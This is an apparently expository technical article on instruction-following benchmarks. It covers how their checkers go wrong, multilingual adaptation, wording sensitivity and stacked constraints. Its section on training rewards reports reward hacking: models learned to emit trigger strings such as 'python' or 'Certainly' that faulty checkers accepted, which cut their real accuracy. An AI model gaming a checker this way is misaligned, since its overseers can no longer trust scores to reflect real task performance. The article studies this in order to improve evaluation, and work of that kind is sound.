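The formula is undefined for an output with no French, because it takes the logarithm of zero. A program that leaves out absent languages would give an all-English output a score of 0, the same score as a perfect output. For cross-lingual prompts, Chen and colleagues also count the language of the instruction as expected. The formula then treats English and French alike, so it cannot distinguish an all-English answer from an all-French one.

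On the Language Confusion Benchmark's data, line-level entropy had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the line-level pass rate (LPR), so the models and languages with the most trouble were mostly the same by either measure. The correlation between word-level entropy and the word-level pass rate (WPR) was weaker, at −0.50, partly because WPR detects only English words in languages with other scripts. Entropy is useful for comparing degrees of mixing, but checking a single answer requires a pass/fail test.

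### Moving constraint benchmarks to other languages

Checking answers to prompts in other languages than English involves more than identifying the language. IFEval's prompts are all in English, and many of its instruction types depend on features of English. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark to French, Japanese and Spanish and adds instructions specific to each language, which a translation of the English set would not test.

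Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted IFEval's prompts to 30 languages. Letter case was an obvious obstacle. An instruction to write in capitals means nothing in Chinese or Arabic, and Python's standard test for capitals returns false for a text that has none, so every Chinese answer would fail. (The paper also names Greek as a language where such instructions don't apply, but Greek has capital letters.)

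Keywords are harder to fix. One IFEval-style instruction requires the word "sneaker" at least ten times. The translated prompt and the stored argument must use the same word, or the checker will search for one that the model never saw. Even when they match, Russian nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so a checker that searches for the dictionary form misses correct uses. Zeng and colleagues found similar mismatches in closing phrases, postscripts and passages that the model had to repeat.

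Punctuation can cause false passes. A "no commas" checker that looks for "," will pass a Chinese text full of "，", the full-width comma. *MaXIFE*, which covers 23 languages, accounts for full-width marks in Chinese and Japanese and for Bengali's own numerals. Word boundaries need separate rules too, so multilingual benchmarks count characters for some languages.

*MaXIFE* uses an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check whether answers follow instructions about tone and style, and ones such as "use at least three different languages". On samples for these instructions that people also graded, the judge agreed with them 97.3% of the time for languages with plentiful data and 94.6% for languages with little.

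To find out how much careful adaptation matters, Zeng and colleagues made two versions of the benchmark for Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese. One was only machine-translated. For the other, they also replaced names, places and topics with local ones, and people reviewed the results. Scores on the machine-translated version understated performance by 7 to 22%. Some of that gap must come from instructions broken in translation, but the localised prompts also covered more familiar subjects, which may have made them easier.

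A low score in another language can come from the model, the translation or the checker, and comparing models sometimes shows which. On *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Qwen2-72B scored 80.4 in English and 39.0 in Hebrew. Aya-Expanse-32B scored 70.8 on the same Hebrew prompts with the same checkers, so most of Qwen2-72B's drop in Hebrew comes from the model itself. In Yoruba the two models scored 19.5 and 19.1, which isn't enough to tell whether the models or the test caused the low scores.

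## How often is the checker itself wrong?

A wrong verdict can come from the checker's code, from the arguments stored with a prompt, from a prompt that no output can satisfy, or from an instruction that people read in different ways. Researchers have found all four in published benchmarks. Now that the best models fail fewer than one IFEval prompt in 20, a few faulty test cases can account for many of the remaining failures.

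### Flawed test cases in IFEval

Dong and colleagues used manual review and reports from other users to correct IFEval before they built IFEval++ on it. They list corrections to 49 of IFEval's 541 prompts, or 9%.

| Fault | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Prompt asks for all capitals or all lowercase; checker also requires English | 29 |
| Prompt asks for two responses; checker also requires them to differ | 4 |
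| Prompt asks for "at least" five sections; checker requires exactly five | 1 |
| Prompt allows only one language but requires words from another | 3 |
| Stored arguments contradict the prompt | 5 |
| Prompt asks for six asterisks but shows seven | 1 |
| Constraints are incompatible | 6 |

The two faults at the top of the table rarely change a verdict. A model that receives an English prompt will nearly always answer in English, and few models would write the same joke twice. The contradictory arguments and incompatible constraints matter more. One prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the stored argument is "less than" six, so an output that follows the prompt fails. Another tells the model to repeat a request that contains a comma and also to use no commas. (Loose scoring can pass such an output, because it deletes the first line before it looks for commas.)

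If all five contradictions work like the one about the letter "o", a model that followed every prompt as well as possible would still fail 11 prompts, for a strict score of 98.0%. The top model on the IFEval leaderboard scores 96.5%, which means it fails about 19. If the model's developer used the original prompts, more than half of those failures could be caused by the benchmark rather than the model.

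The three language prompts have the opposite effect. One asks for a joke that is entirely in Swahili but contains the English words "thursday" and "amalgamation". No joke can meet both requirements, but the checker tests only for the main language, so a mostly Swahili joke passes.

Dong and colleagues also describe a fault in the checker's code. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the counting function handled only the letters a to z, so they extended it to any character. For the faults in the table, they mostly rewrote the prompt to fit the checker, which makes the test consistent but can change the task. The prompt about the letter "o" now requires fewer than six.

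### When readers disagree

Some verdicts are wrong only on one reading of the instruction. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, includes a prompt that tells the model to begin with the word "Observando". Claude Haiku 4.5 began with a Markdown heading whose first word was "Observando", so the output started with "#" and failed the check. A person looking at the formatted page would see "Observando" first. Haiku did this on 13 prompts, and *CAPITU* counts them as the model's failures, which is reasonable if another program will read the raw text.

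Human labels are therefore not a perfect standard either. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests LLM judges, annotators labelled whether responses followed a wide range of constraints, including some that code cannot check. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 at first and 0.87 in cross-validation. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

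Annotators labelled about 75% of the constraints as followed. Two annotators labelling at random at that rate would agree 62% of the time, so a kappa of 0.67 means the actual annotators agreed on roughly 87% of labels.

### Two blind audits

CAPITU's prompts are about eight works of Brazilian literature and contain 59 types of instruction, all checked by code. Some are specific to Portuguese, such as a limit on adverbs ending in "-mente". To audit the checkers, Bonás and colleagues sampled 100 verdicts (47 fails and 53 passes) on outputs from six models, spread across instruction categories and difficulty levels. One annotator judged whether each output followed the instruction, without seeing the checker's verdict.

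The annotator agreed with the checker in 92 cases. All eight disagreements were false fails:

- Five outputs were proper bullet lists, but the checker required a minimum number of items that the prompt did not mention.
- Two contained "nos" in the sense of "in the", which the checker mistook for a first-person pronoun.
- One used a connective that was missing from the checker's list.

Of the 47 fail verdicts in the sample, 17% were wrong. This error rate is more informative than the 92% agreement rate, which depends on the researchers' choice to sample passes and fails in nearly equal numbers.

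Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, audited 19 checkers for a benchmark that puts up to 20 instructions in one prompt. They compared the checkers' verdicts with about 500 hand labels (15 to 31 per checker) made without knowledge of those verdicts. Eighteen checkers matched every label. The remaining checker, which tests whether an output names at least two sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 outputs.

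These results describe the checkers after repair. The audit found that the checker for short titles had wrongly accepted the opening line of a code fence as a title, and the researchers fixed this before calculating agreement. After an earlier pilot audit, they had also relaxed several rules, for example by accepting any kind of list marker, which changed 8.0% of verdicts. Benchmark checkers that haven't been audited and repaired in this way may be closer to the unrepaired versions.

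### What no errors in 53 passes can show

CAPITU's audit found no false passes, but a small sample can easily miss an uncommon error. If a share p of all passes were false, the chance of finding none in 53 randomly chosen passes would be (1 − p)⁵³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that the sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/53) ≈ 0.055

The audit shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5.5% of passes are false. To get that bound below 1%, the annotator would have had to check 299 passes and find no errors.

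A false-pass rate at the 5.5% bound could still mean that the checker misses a large share of violations, because passes usually far outnumber violations. Suppose a checker gives 900 passes and 100 fails. At the audit's rate, 17 of the fails are false, so the checker caught 83 real violations. If 5.5% of the passes are false, it missed about 50 others, which is more than a third of all violations, and the true score is 86.7% rather than 90%. Bonás and colleagues conclude that their reported scores are lower bounds on true performance. That may well be right, but 53 passes are too few to establish it.

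The bound is also an average over all the checkers. With 59 instruction types and 53 audited passes, at least six types had no audited pass, so a checker that accepted everything could have gone unnoticed. Anand and Chattaraj avoided this by sampling each checker separately, but their samples per checker are smaller. By the same formula, 15 labels without an error give an upper bound of 18% on the error rate, and 31 labels give 9%. These bounds cover false passes and false failures together. The bound on false passes alone is weaker because only some of the labelled outputs had passed.

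### Why false fails are more common

Most text checkers search for a pattern or an item on a list. Whether a checker wrongly passes or wrongly fails a text depends on whether the search finds too little or too much, and on whether the prompt requires or forbids what it searches for.

| | Search finds too little | Search finds too much |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt requires it | False fail: a valid connective is not on the list | False pass: a code fence counts as a title |
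| Prompt forbids it | False pass: a full-width Chinese comma is not "," | False fail: "nos" counts as a pronoun |

Programmers tend to list the forms they can think of, and models write many others. A checker can therefore fail text that meets a requirement in an unlisted form, or pass text that breaks a prohibition in one. Such false passes are rare in practice because models seldom break prohibitions. The 18 models tested on CAPITU kept 99.1% of them. Bonás and colleagues left out instructions such as "avoid clichés" because any cliché missing from the list would pass.

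A checker is more likely to give a false pass when it tests a by-product of the task instead of the task itself. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives examples from tests of AI agents that use software tools, though these tests don't check text constraints. In one example, a user asks to return two orders, and the agent passes even though it transfers the user to a human without processing either return. The paper attributes such errors to tests that accept an unchanged database or use an incomplete rubric. In this set of 112 retail tasks, human experts disagreed with the official result 11 times, over three false passes and eight false fails. Across four families of benchmarks, the experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official labels, or 18.5%.

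### When the checker supplies a training reward

In an evaluation, a wrong verdict changes a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it can also change the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of this problem. They write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of right responses that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong response falls from 1 to

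J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Training that favours responses with above-average rewards relies on J, the pass rate of correct responses minus the pass rate of wrong ones, so a smaller J weakens the signal. If the checker passes 5% of wrong responses and fails 10% of correct ones, J is 0.85 and the model learns a little more slowly. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about which responses are correct, and below 0 training favours wrong responses.

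The effect is much worse if the model can learn to produce whatever triggers a false pass. The table gives some of the results that Gupta and Joshi collected. They all come from mathematics and programming, not from length, format or language constraints.

| Error in the reward | Field | Accuracy with the error | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Mathematics | 72.0% | 75.9% |
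| False fails by an ordinary rule-based checker | Mathematics | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| False pass triggered by "python" | Arithmetic | 0.6% | 85.6% |
| False pass triggered by the opening "Certainly" | Arithmetic | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Random errors, mostly false fails (J = 0.3) | Programming | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Random errors, mostly false passes (J = 0.3) | Programming | 14.6% | 20.8% |

The first result is for Qwen2.5-7B, and other models tolerate less. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. In the arithmetic experiments, the damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little to be worth learning.

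False fails can also train a model into bad habits if they follow a pattern. When one checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Checkers for text constraints could have similar effects. If CAPITU's hidden minimum for bullet lists were used as a reward, a model would learn to write longer lists than the user asked for. The faulty title checker would reward opening with a code fence, so training would make that more common. The size of these effects is unknown.

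An audit before training might miss such errors because the model's outputs change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### How to test a checker

The easiest way to test a checker is to run it on short, hand-written outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Google Research's *instructions test* (2024) does this for IFEval's checkers. Its most useful cases are near misses. For instance, a response containing "Generative" must pass when "gene" is forbidden, and two identical responses must fail when the prompt requires two different ones.

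The file also has gaps. It tests the letter counter on "T", "a" and "p" but never on "#", so it could not reveal the fault that Dong and colleagues later corrected. The test for "p" seems to use the wrong message. The file defines a message with three p's, but the test runs on one with none, so it would miss a small counting error. The three tests of the language checker use only outputs that should pass, so a checker that accepted everything would pass all three. Each checker also needs tests on outputs that should fail, including some that break the constraint in an unexpected way.

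Such tests also reflect how the programmer reads the instruction. In Google Research's tests, a response containing "My answer is no." should pass even when several more sentences follow, although one IFEval prompt tells the model to "just choose one phrase".

A feasibility test checks whether any output can satisfy the whole prompt. The simplest way is to write one and run the checkers on it. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which extends IFEval to more instructions per prompt, uses an algorithm to select only compatible instructions. Bonás and colleagues chose CAPITU's combinations by hand, but one published prompt requires exactly eight lines whose first letters spell "CÉU", which has three letters. They describe the checker as using the first letter of each sentence, so three sentences spread over eight lines might pass, even though the prompt specifies the first letter of each line.

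Anand and Chattaraj found that 15 of their 231 pairs of instructions are logically incompatible, nine of them because of JSON. They kept these combinations, arguing that real prompts contain them too. A prompt with 20 of their 22 instructions always includes several of these pairs, so even an ideal response would break at least two instructions.

A language model can help screen large sets of prompts. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt with its arguments and the checker's source code, and it flagged 898 of 900 cases into which they had inserted errors. They had refined its instructions on those same cases and preferred false alarms to missed faults, so the result shows that the model is useful as a filter, but not how many naturally occurring faults it would find.

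Blind human labels can catch errors that nobody thought to write a test for. The two audits suggest sampling each checker's passes and fails separately, and labelling new outputs after any repair. Unusual scores can show where to look first. On CAPITU's punctuation instructions, GPT-5 models scored 80 to 90%, mostly because they failed a requirement to include a quotation, while most other models scored 100%. When strong models fail an easy instruction that weaker ones pass, an annotator should read those outputs before concluding that the models are at fault.

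## Does a high score mean that a model follows instructions in general?

Even if every verdict were correct, an IFEval score would cover only 25 types of constraint, one version of each prompt and no more than three constraints at a time. A developer who chooses a model because it scored 96% will probably use it with other types of constraint, other phrasings and more constraints at once. When researchers varied each of these, scores usually fell.

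### Unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench to test constraints that are not in IFEval (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). They collected some of its 58 constraint types from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only types that a short Python program can check. These range from ordinary constraints, such as a minimum and maximum number of words, to deliberately awkward ones, such as making every Nth word French or writing two statements for every question.

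The researchers added one or two of these constraints to each of 300 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used only conversations held back from WildChat's public release. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, published early scores for several models.

| Model, 2025 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
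| OpenAI o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3 | 35.0 |

The IFEval scores of o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet were less than 4 points apart, but their IFBench scores were 27 points apart.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The gap between the two columns is weak evidence for this, because the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained two versions of one model on the same prompts by different methods. One version scored ten points higher than the other on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7), but only about one point higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3).

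Even the numbers in the training constraints affected scores. In one experiment, a model trained on limits such as "at most 30 sentences" and tested on limits of 20 or fewer consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

IFBench scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. That gap of 0.4 points is about one prompt in 300, much smaller than the sampling error on a score of 83%, which is about 4 points either way. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped IFBench from its overall index in June because it no longer separated the leading models well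 enough.

This rise does not show whether models have become better at unfamiliar constraints. Ai2 published the 58 types and their checkers in 2025, so developers have had time to train on them or on similar ones. IFBench may now have the same problem that Pyatkin and colleagues criticised in IFEval.

Scores can also depend on when the user gives the constraint. In a second version of IFBench, the model has already answered the request when the user asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint. A model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 when the constraint came with the request and 71.7 when it came afterwards. With IFEval's constraints, it scored slightly lower when the constraint came afterwards (85.2 against 89.1). *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) uses new prompts to compare reasoning models with versions that do not reason. Reasoning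 lowered compliance with checkable instructions only for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's models, but more reasoning models had trouble in multi-turn conversations.

### Small changes to a prompt

A model can also pass a prompt and fail a very similar one. Dong and colleagues first showed this with word limits. They took 48 IFEval prompts that specify a length and varied only the relation (at least, at most or around) and the number, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. They ran the resulting 10,944 prompts (3 × 76 × 48) on one model, Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail. Any answer that fits the lower limit also fits the higher one, so the model must have written a different, longer answer. Compliance was most erratic for "around".

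They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A language model wrote the variants in three ways, with three of each per prompt:

- *Rephrasing* changes the wording and keeps the requirements. A request for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words becomes a request for a "blog-style article" of the same minimum length.
- *Distractor addition* adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The checker ignores the new constraint and tests only the original ones.
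- *Reconfiguration* changes the constraint's details, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. If the constraint has no details to change, as with "answer in JSON", the task changes instead.

For a group of k related prompts with outputs y₁ to yₖ, the score is

reliable@k = 1 if all of y₁, …, yₖ pass, and 0 otherwise

and the benchmark reports the average over all groups. With k = 1, this is ordinary prompt-level accuracy. In the table, each of the three middle columns covers the original prompt and three variants, and the last column covers all ten prompts.

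| Model | IFEval | Rephrased, reliable@4 | Distractor, reliable@4 | Reconfigured, reliable@4 | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5's score fell from 95.9 to 78.4, a relative fall of 18.3%, the smallest among the 46 models. Rephrasing usually lowered scores the least. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh by reliable@10.

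Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if all ten are equally easy, so the 18.3% drop doesn't measure how much harder the variants are. If a model had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, its reliable@10 would be only 0.959¹⁰, or 65.8%. GPT-5 failed at least one prompt in about 117 of the 541 groups. If it failed exactly one in each of those groups, its average accuracy over all 5,410 prompts would be 97.8%, higher than its IFEval score. The 78.4% is still useful to a company whose customers phrase the same request in many ways, because it estimates the share of request types that will work for all of them.

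Reliable@10 is also sensitive to faulty prompts, because a single prompt that no answer can pass fails its whole group. If 1% of the generated variants were faulty, nearly 9% of groups would contain one. Dong and colleagues used another model to screen the variants. GPT-5's results show that at least 78.4% of the groups can be passed.

A model's own confidence poorly predicts which prompts it will fail. Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models to rate, from 0 to 9, how likely they were to follow each prompt. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52. AUROC is the probability that a prompt the model followed gets a higher rating than one it did not, so 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations reached about 0.76. Generating several answers and using a checker to pick one that passes worked better. With three answers per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B exceeded LLaMA-3.3-70B's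 single-answer score of 71.0.

### The same requirement in different words

Reconfiguration changes what the checker tests, and a distractor gives the model more to do. Zhan and colleagues built WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation) to isolate the effect of wording. It keeps the task, target, checker and model settings fixed and changes only the sentence that states the constraint. Each of its 100 short factual or explanatory tasks has an exact word count as its target. The researchers collected three answers per wording from each of up to 13 models.

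Across nine models, 54.9% of answers complied with "Answer using exactly N words". Compliance fell to 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number at the end, and to 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The table also includes wordings from two other tests with 11 models, in which about 49% of answers complied with the basic wording. Differences are in percentage points from the basic wording in the same test.

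| Wording | Compliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | −12.2 |
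| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% | −21.1 |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | −30.5 |

Models' difficulty with negation, which earlier research has often found, does not explain these results. The sentence with the number at the end contains no negation, but it did almost as badly as the "avoid" sentence. "Do not fail to" and "Avoid giving an answer that is not" each contain two negative expressions, and neither differed significantly from the basic wording. Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, word order and the scope of the negation all contribute. Their wordings vary several of these at once, so the data cannot show how much each one matters.

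A simpler pattern also fits the table. Scores fell by at most 6.7 points for the three wordings that contain the phrase "exactly N words", and by at least 8.6 points for all the others. Models may have seen that phrase far more often in training than "no word count except N". This is a guess, because Zhan and colleagues did not test the phrase separately.

Ambiguity does not explain the differences either. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words. They also all agreed on the meaning of the basic wording, yet the models complied with it 12.2 points more often.

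Wording can change which model ranks first. Changing the instruction to "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs that could be ranked under both wordings, or about 13 of the 55 possible pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Even the wording that changed the ranking least reversed 7.4% of pairs.

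Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect for a keyword that had to appear exactly once. Across six models, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" version, mainly because models left the keyword out, as though the instruction had banned it.

The JSON constraint gave the opposite result. The output had to be valid JSON with exactly the requested fields and nothing else. Six models complied 13.1% of the time with the positive instruction, 16.1% with a direct negative and 20.6% with "avoid". Nearly all the failures were outputs that did not parse. Rates this low from capable models suggest a shared formatting error, perhaps the code fences that often break a strict parser, but the published results do not identify the cause. A fixed penalty for negative instructions cannot correct for wording, because negative wording can raise or lower compliance depending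 on the constraint.

WISE mostly covers English answers of 5 to 12 words, so the differences it reports may not carry over to a 100-word summary. They are still large enough to matter when two benchmarks each use a single template per constraint and those templates differ.

### Many constraints at once

Suppose a model keeps each constraint 95% of the time, and failing one makes it no more likely to fail another. The chance that it keeps all of ten constraints is

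0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four answers in ten would break at least one. With 20 constraints, the figure falls to 36%. The average share of constraints kept would remain 95% in both cases.

In practice that average falls too. Anand and Chattaraj gave three models random combinations of 1 to 20 instructions, drawn from 22 that a program can check. The table shows the mean share of instructions the models followed when writing advice.

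| Instructions in the prompt | 1 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

If the instructions did not affect each other, every row would stay near 96%. With 20 instructions, Sonnet followed about 12 and GPT-5-mini followed four.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because of the contradictory pairs described earlier. The researchers did not test prompts with exactly ten instructions, but their list of contradictory pairs implies that only 16% of the 646,646 ways to choose ten instructions from the 22 avoid every such pair. Even a perfect model could therefore follow all ten in at most 16% of such prompts, far below the 60% that the independence formula gives. Contradictory pairs cannot explain all of the decline, since an ideal answer could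 still follow up to 18 of 20 instructions.

Pyatkin and colleagues measured how often models met every constraint in prompts with up to five constraints, excluding combinations known to conflict. Qwen-72B did so in 26% of cases, Llama 3.1 405B in 21% and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, in 6%. By comparison, a model that met each of five constraints 95% of the time, independently, would meet all five 77% of the time. These are older models, and many of the constraints were hard individually, so combining constraints does not fully explain the low rates. But 54% of the fully correct cases came from prompts with one constraint, and only 2% came from prompts with five.

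Compatible instructions can still interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj tested every pair of instructions and compared the rate at which Sonnet followed both with the product of the rates for each one alone. For about 12% of the possible pairs, the joint rate was significantly lower than the product. Their published 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not contain this estimate, so the exact share is doubtful. Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullets when that was the only instruction, and always included a section of assumptions when asked only for that, but it never did both when given both instructions. It probably listed the assumptions as extra bullets.

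GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts between pairs of instructions of the three models but the steepest fall, so adding instructions seems to make them harder to follow even when they don't conflict. The fall also depends on the task. When the models wrote code under 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 44.3% of them, almost as many as Sonnet (44.7%) and well above Gemini (34.4%).

Reorganising the prompt can recover part of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet rewrite each list of instructions, grouping them by type, merging overlaps and stating which instruction takes priority in a conflict. On prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, but did not change significantly for Sonnet. Reordering the original list, or padding it to the length of the rewritten one, barely helped the two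 weaker models.

### What to report besides an average

Models with the same average score can have very different patterns of failure. Suppose three models each answer 100 tasks, with the same ten wordings of the constraint for every task, and each model passes 900 of the 1,000 prompts.

| Where the 100 failures occur | Average | Tasks passed in all ten wordings | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
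| All ten wordings of ten tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One wording of every task, spread evenly over the ten wordings | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| The same wording of every task | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The model in the top row has trouble with particular tasks, which a developer can test for in advance. The model in the bottom row needs only a different prompt template. Neither remedy would fix the unreliability of the model in the middle row. Readers need all three figures to tell these models apart, so an evaluator should publish reliable@k, the average over the same prompts, and the results for each wording.

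Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the mean score across wordings, the lowest score, the gap between the highest and lowest, and how much the ranking of models changes. They also recommend reporting opposite failures separately, such as answers that are too long and answers that are too short. The evaluator should list the wordings used, because anyone can lower the worst-case score by adding an odder wording.

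For prompts with several constraints, the evaluator should report both the share of constraints met and the share of answers that meet all of them, broken down by the number of constraints. In Anand and Chattaraj's test, Sonnet followed 82.7% of instructions when a prompt contained five. With that average, anywhere from 14% to 83% of answers could have followed all five, depending on whether the failures were spread across many answers or concentrated in a few. Contradictory combinations should go in a separate row so that they don't count against the model.

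Scores for each constraint type show whether a model is weak at a particular skill, such as counting or copying. To test a model on unfamiliar types, the evaluator has to keep some constraints and their checkers private, or write new ones for each round of testing, because developers can train on whatever is public.

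## Which errors pass every constraint check?

A model could satisfy every constraint, however the user words it, and still write false summaries. Length, format and language checkers take only the output and the constraint as input, not the source text or facts about the world, and they measure a few properties of the output. A change that leaves those properties the same therefore cannot change the result of the check, even if it makes the output false.

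In symbols, let y be an output, k a constraint and φ(y) the property that the checker measures, such as the word count. Then

verdict(y, k) = g(φ(y), k)

where g is the rule that compares the property with the constraint. If φ(y′) = φ(y), then y and y′ get the same verdict. Whether y is true also depends on x, the source text or the state of the world, and x does not appear in the formula. So the argument also works with the output held fixed. If TechCorp's revenue had been $2.7 billion instead of $2.1 billion, the original summary would be false and would pass the same checks.

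### One figure and one name

The French summary of the TechCorp article contained this sentence:

"TechCorp a réalisé un chiffre d'affaires de 2,1 milliards de dollars, moins que prévu."

Replacing one name and one figure gives:

"DataCorp a réalisé un chiffre d'affaires de 2,7 milliards de dollars, moins que prévu."

| Property | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Words, split at spaces | 14 | 14 |
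| Words, by IFEval's rule | 16 | 16 |
| Characters | 86 | 86 |
| As the only field of a JSON object | parses | parses |
| Most probable language | French | French |
| Agrees with the article | yes | no |

The new name slightly changes the n-grams that a language identifier uses, but French still scores well above other languages because of the rest of the sentence. The word count can also change within the 100-word limit, so a model could add an invented 80-word interview with the chief executive and still pass.

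The errors that pass every constraint check are ordinary ones, such as swapped entities and wrong numbers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes both "entity swap" and "numerical error" in the ten error types it tells an LLM judge to look for in summaries of financial texts.

The IFEval paper by Zhou and colleagues contains a similar case. One sample prompt is a request for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, with the location and year, and it has a limit of "less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. Only the word limit is marked as verifiable, and the 11-word response meets it. "Mary Smith, Paris, France, 1950" or "I don't know" would also pass, because no checker tests for the three requested items.

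### Eleven types of hallucination

Checkers miss much of what researchers call hallucination, as the taxonomy of Xu and colleagues shows. The table applies the taxonomy to the running example, with checkers for length, format and language. "By accident" means a checker can catch the error only through a side effect, such as extra length.

| Type | Can a checker catch it? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
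| Task type inconsistency | by accident | A translation of the whole article fails because it is too long |
| Task requirement inconsistency | yes for length, format and language; mostly no for subject and tone | A summary of 140 words fails, but a sarcastic one passes |
| Contradiction with input content | no | Revenue of 2.7 billion instead of 2.1 |
| Baseless information | by accident | An invented detail fails only if it takes the summary over 100 words |
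| Information omission | by accident | A missing fact fails only if it leaves a required field out or the text too short |
| Contradiction within output content | no | The summary puts revenue both above and below the forecast |
| Structural incoherence | by accident | Repetition may exceed the limit, and unfinished JSON does not parse |
| Factual recall error | no | The wrong year for the company's founding |
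| Factual inference error | no | Real events in the wrong causal order |
| Fabricated entity | no | A subsidiary that does not exist |
| Fictional attribution | by accident | An invented quotation fails only if it makes the text too long |

Even when a constraint check happens to flag an output that contains a hallucination, the model can fix the violation without removing the hallucination. If an invented quotation takes a summary to 120 words when the limit is 100, the model can cut 20 words elsewhere and keep the quotation.

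A program could find some contradictions within the output without the article. For example, if the JSON has a separate revenue field that contains 2.1 while the summary gives 2,7, a rule that compares the two would find the conflict. Ordinary length, format and language checks don't include such a rule, and the rule would find nothing if both figures were 2.7.

### Constraints that reach some content

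Some constraints, including several types in IFEval, test content because their writers put facts into them. A required keyword ensures that a summary mentions supply chains, but a sentence wrongly crediting supply chains with record sales would also pass. The instruction to repeat the request is stricter, because any changed word fails the check.

Checking a value against a list of allowed values catches invented values, but not wrong choices from the list. If the forecast field must contain "above", "below" or "in line", a model can still choose the wrong one. In *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test in which models select items by identifier, two of the 40 responses in the second episode were valid JSON but contained identifiers that did not exist, S207 and S146. Looking up each identifier catches this kind of fabrication, but it cannot show whether a real identifier was a good choice.

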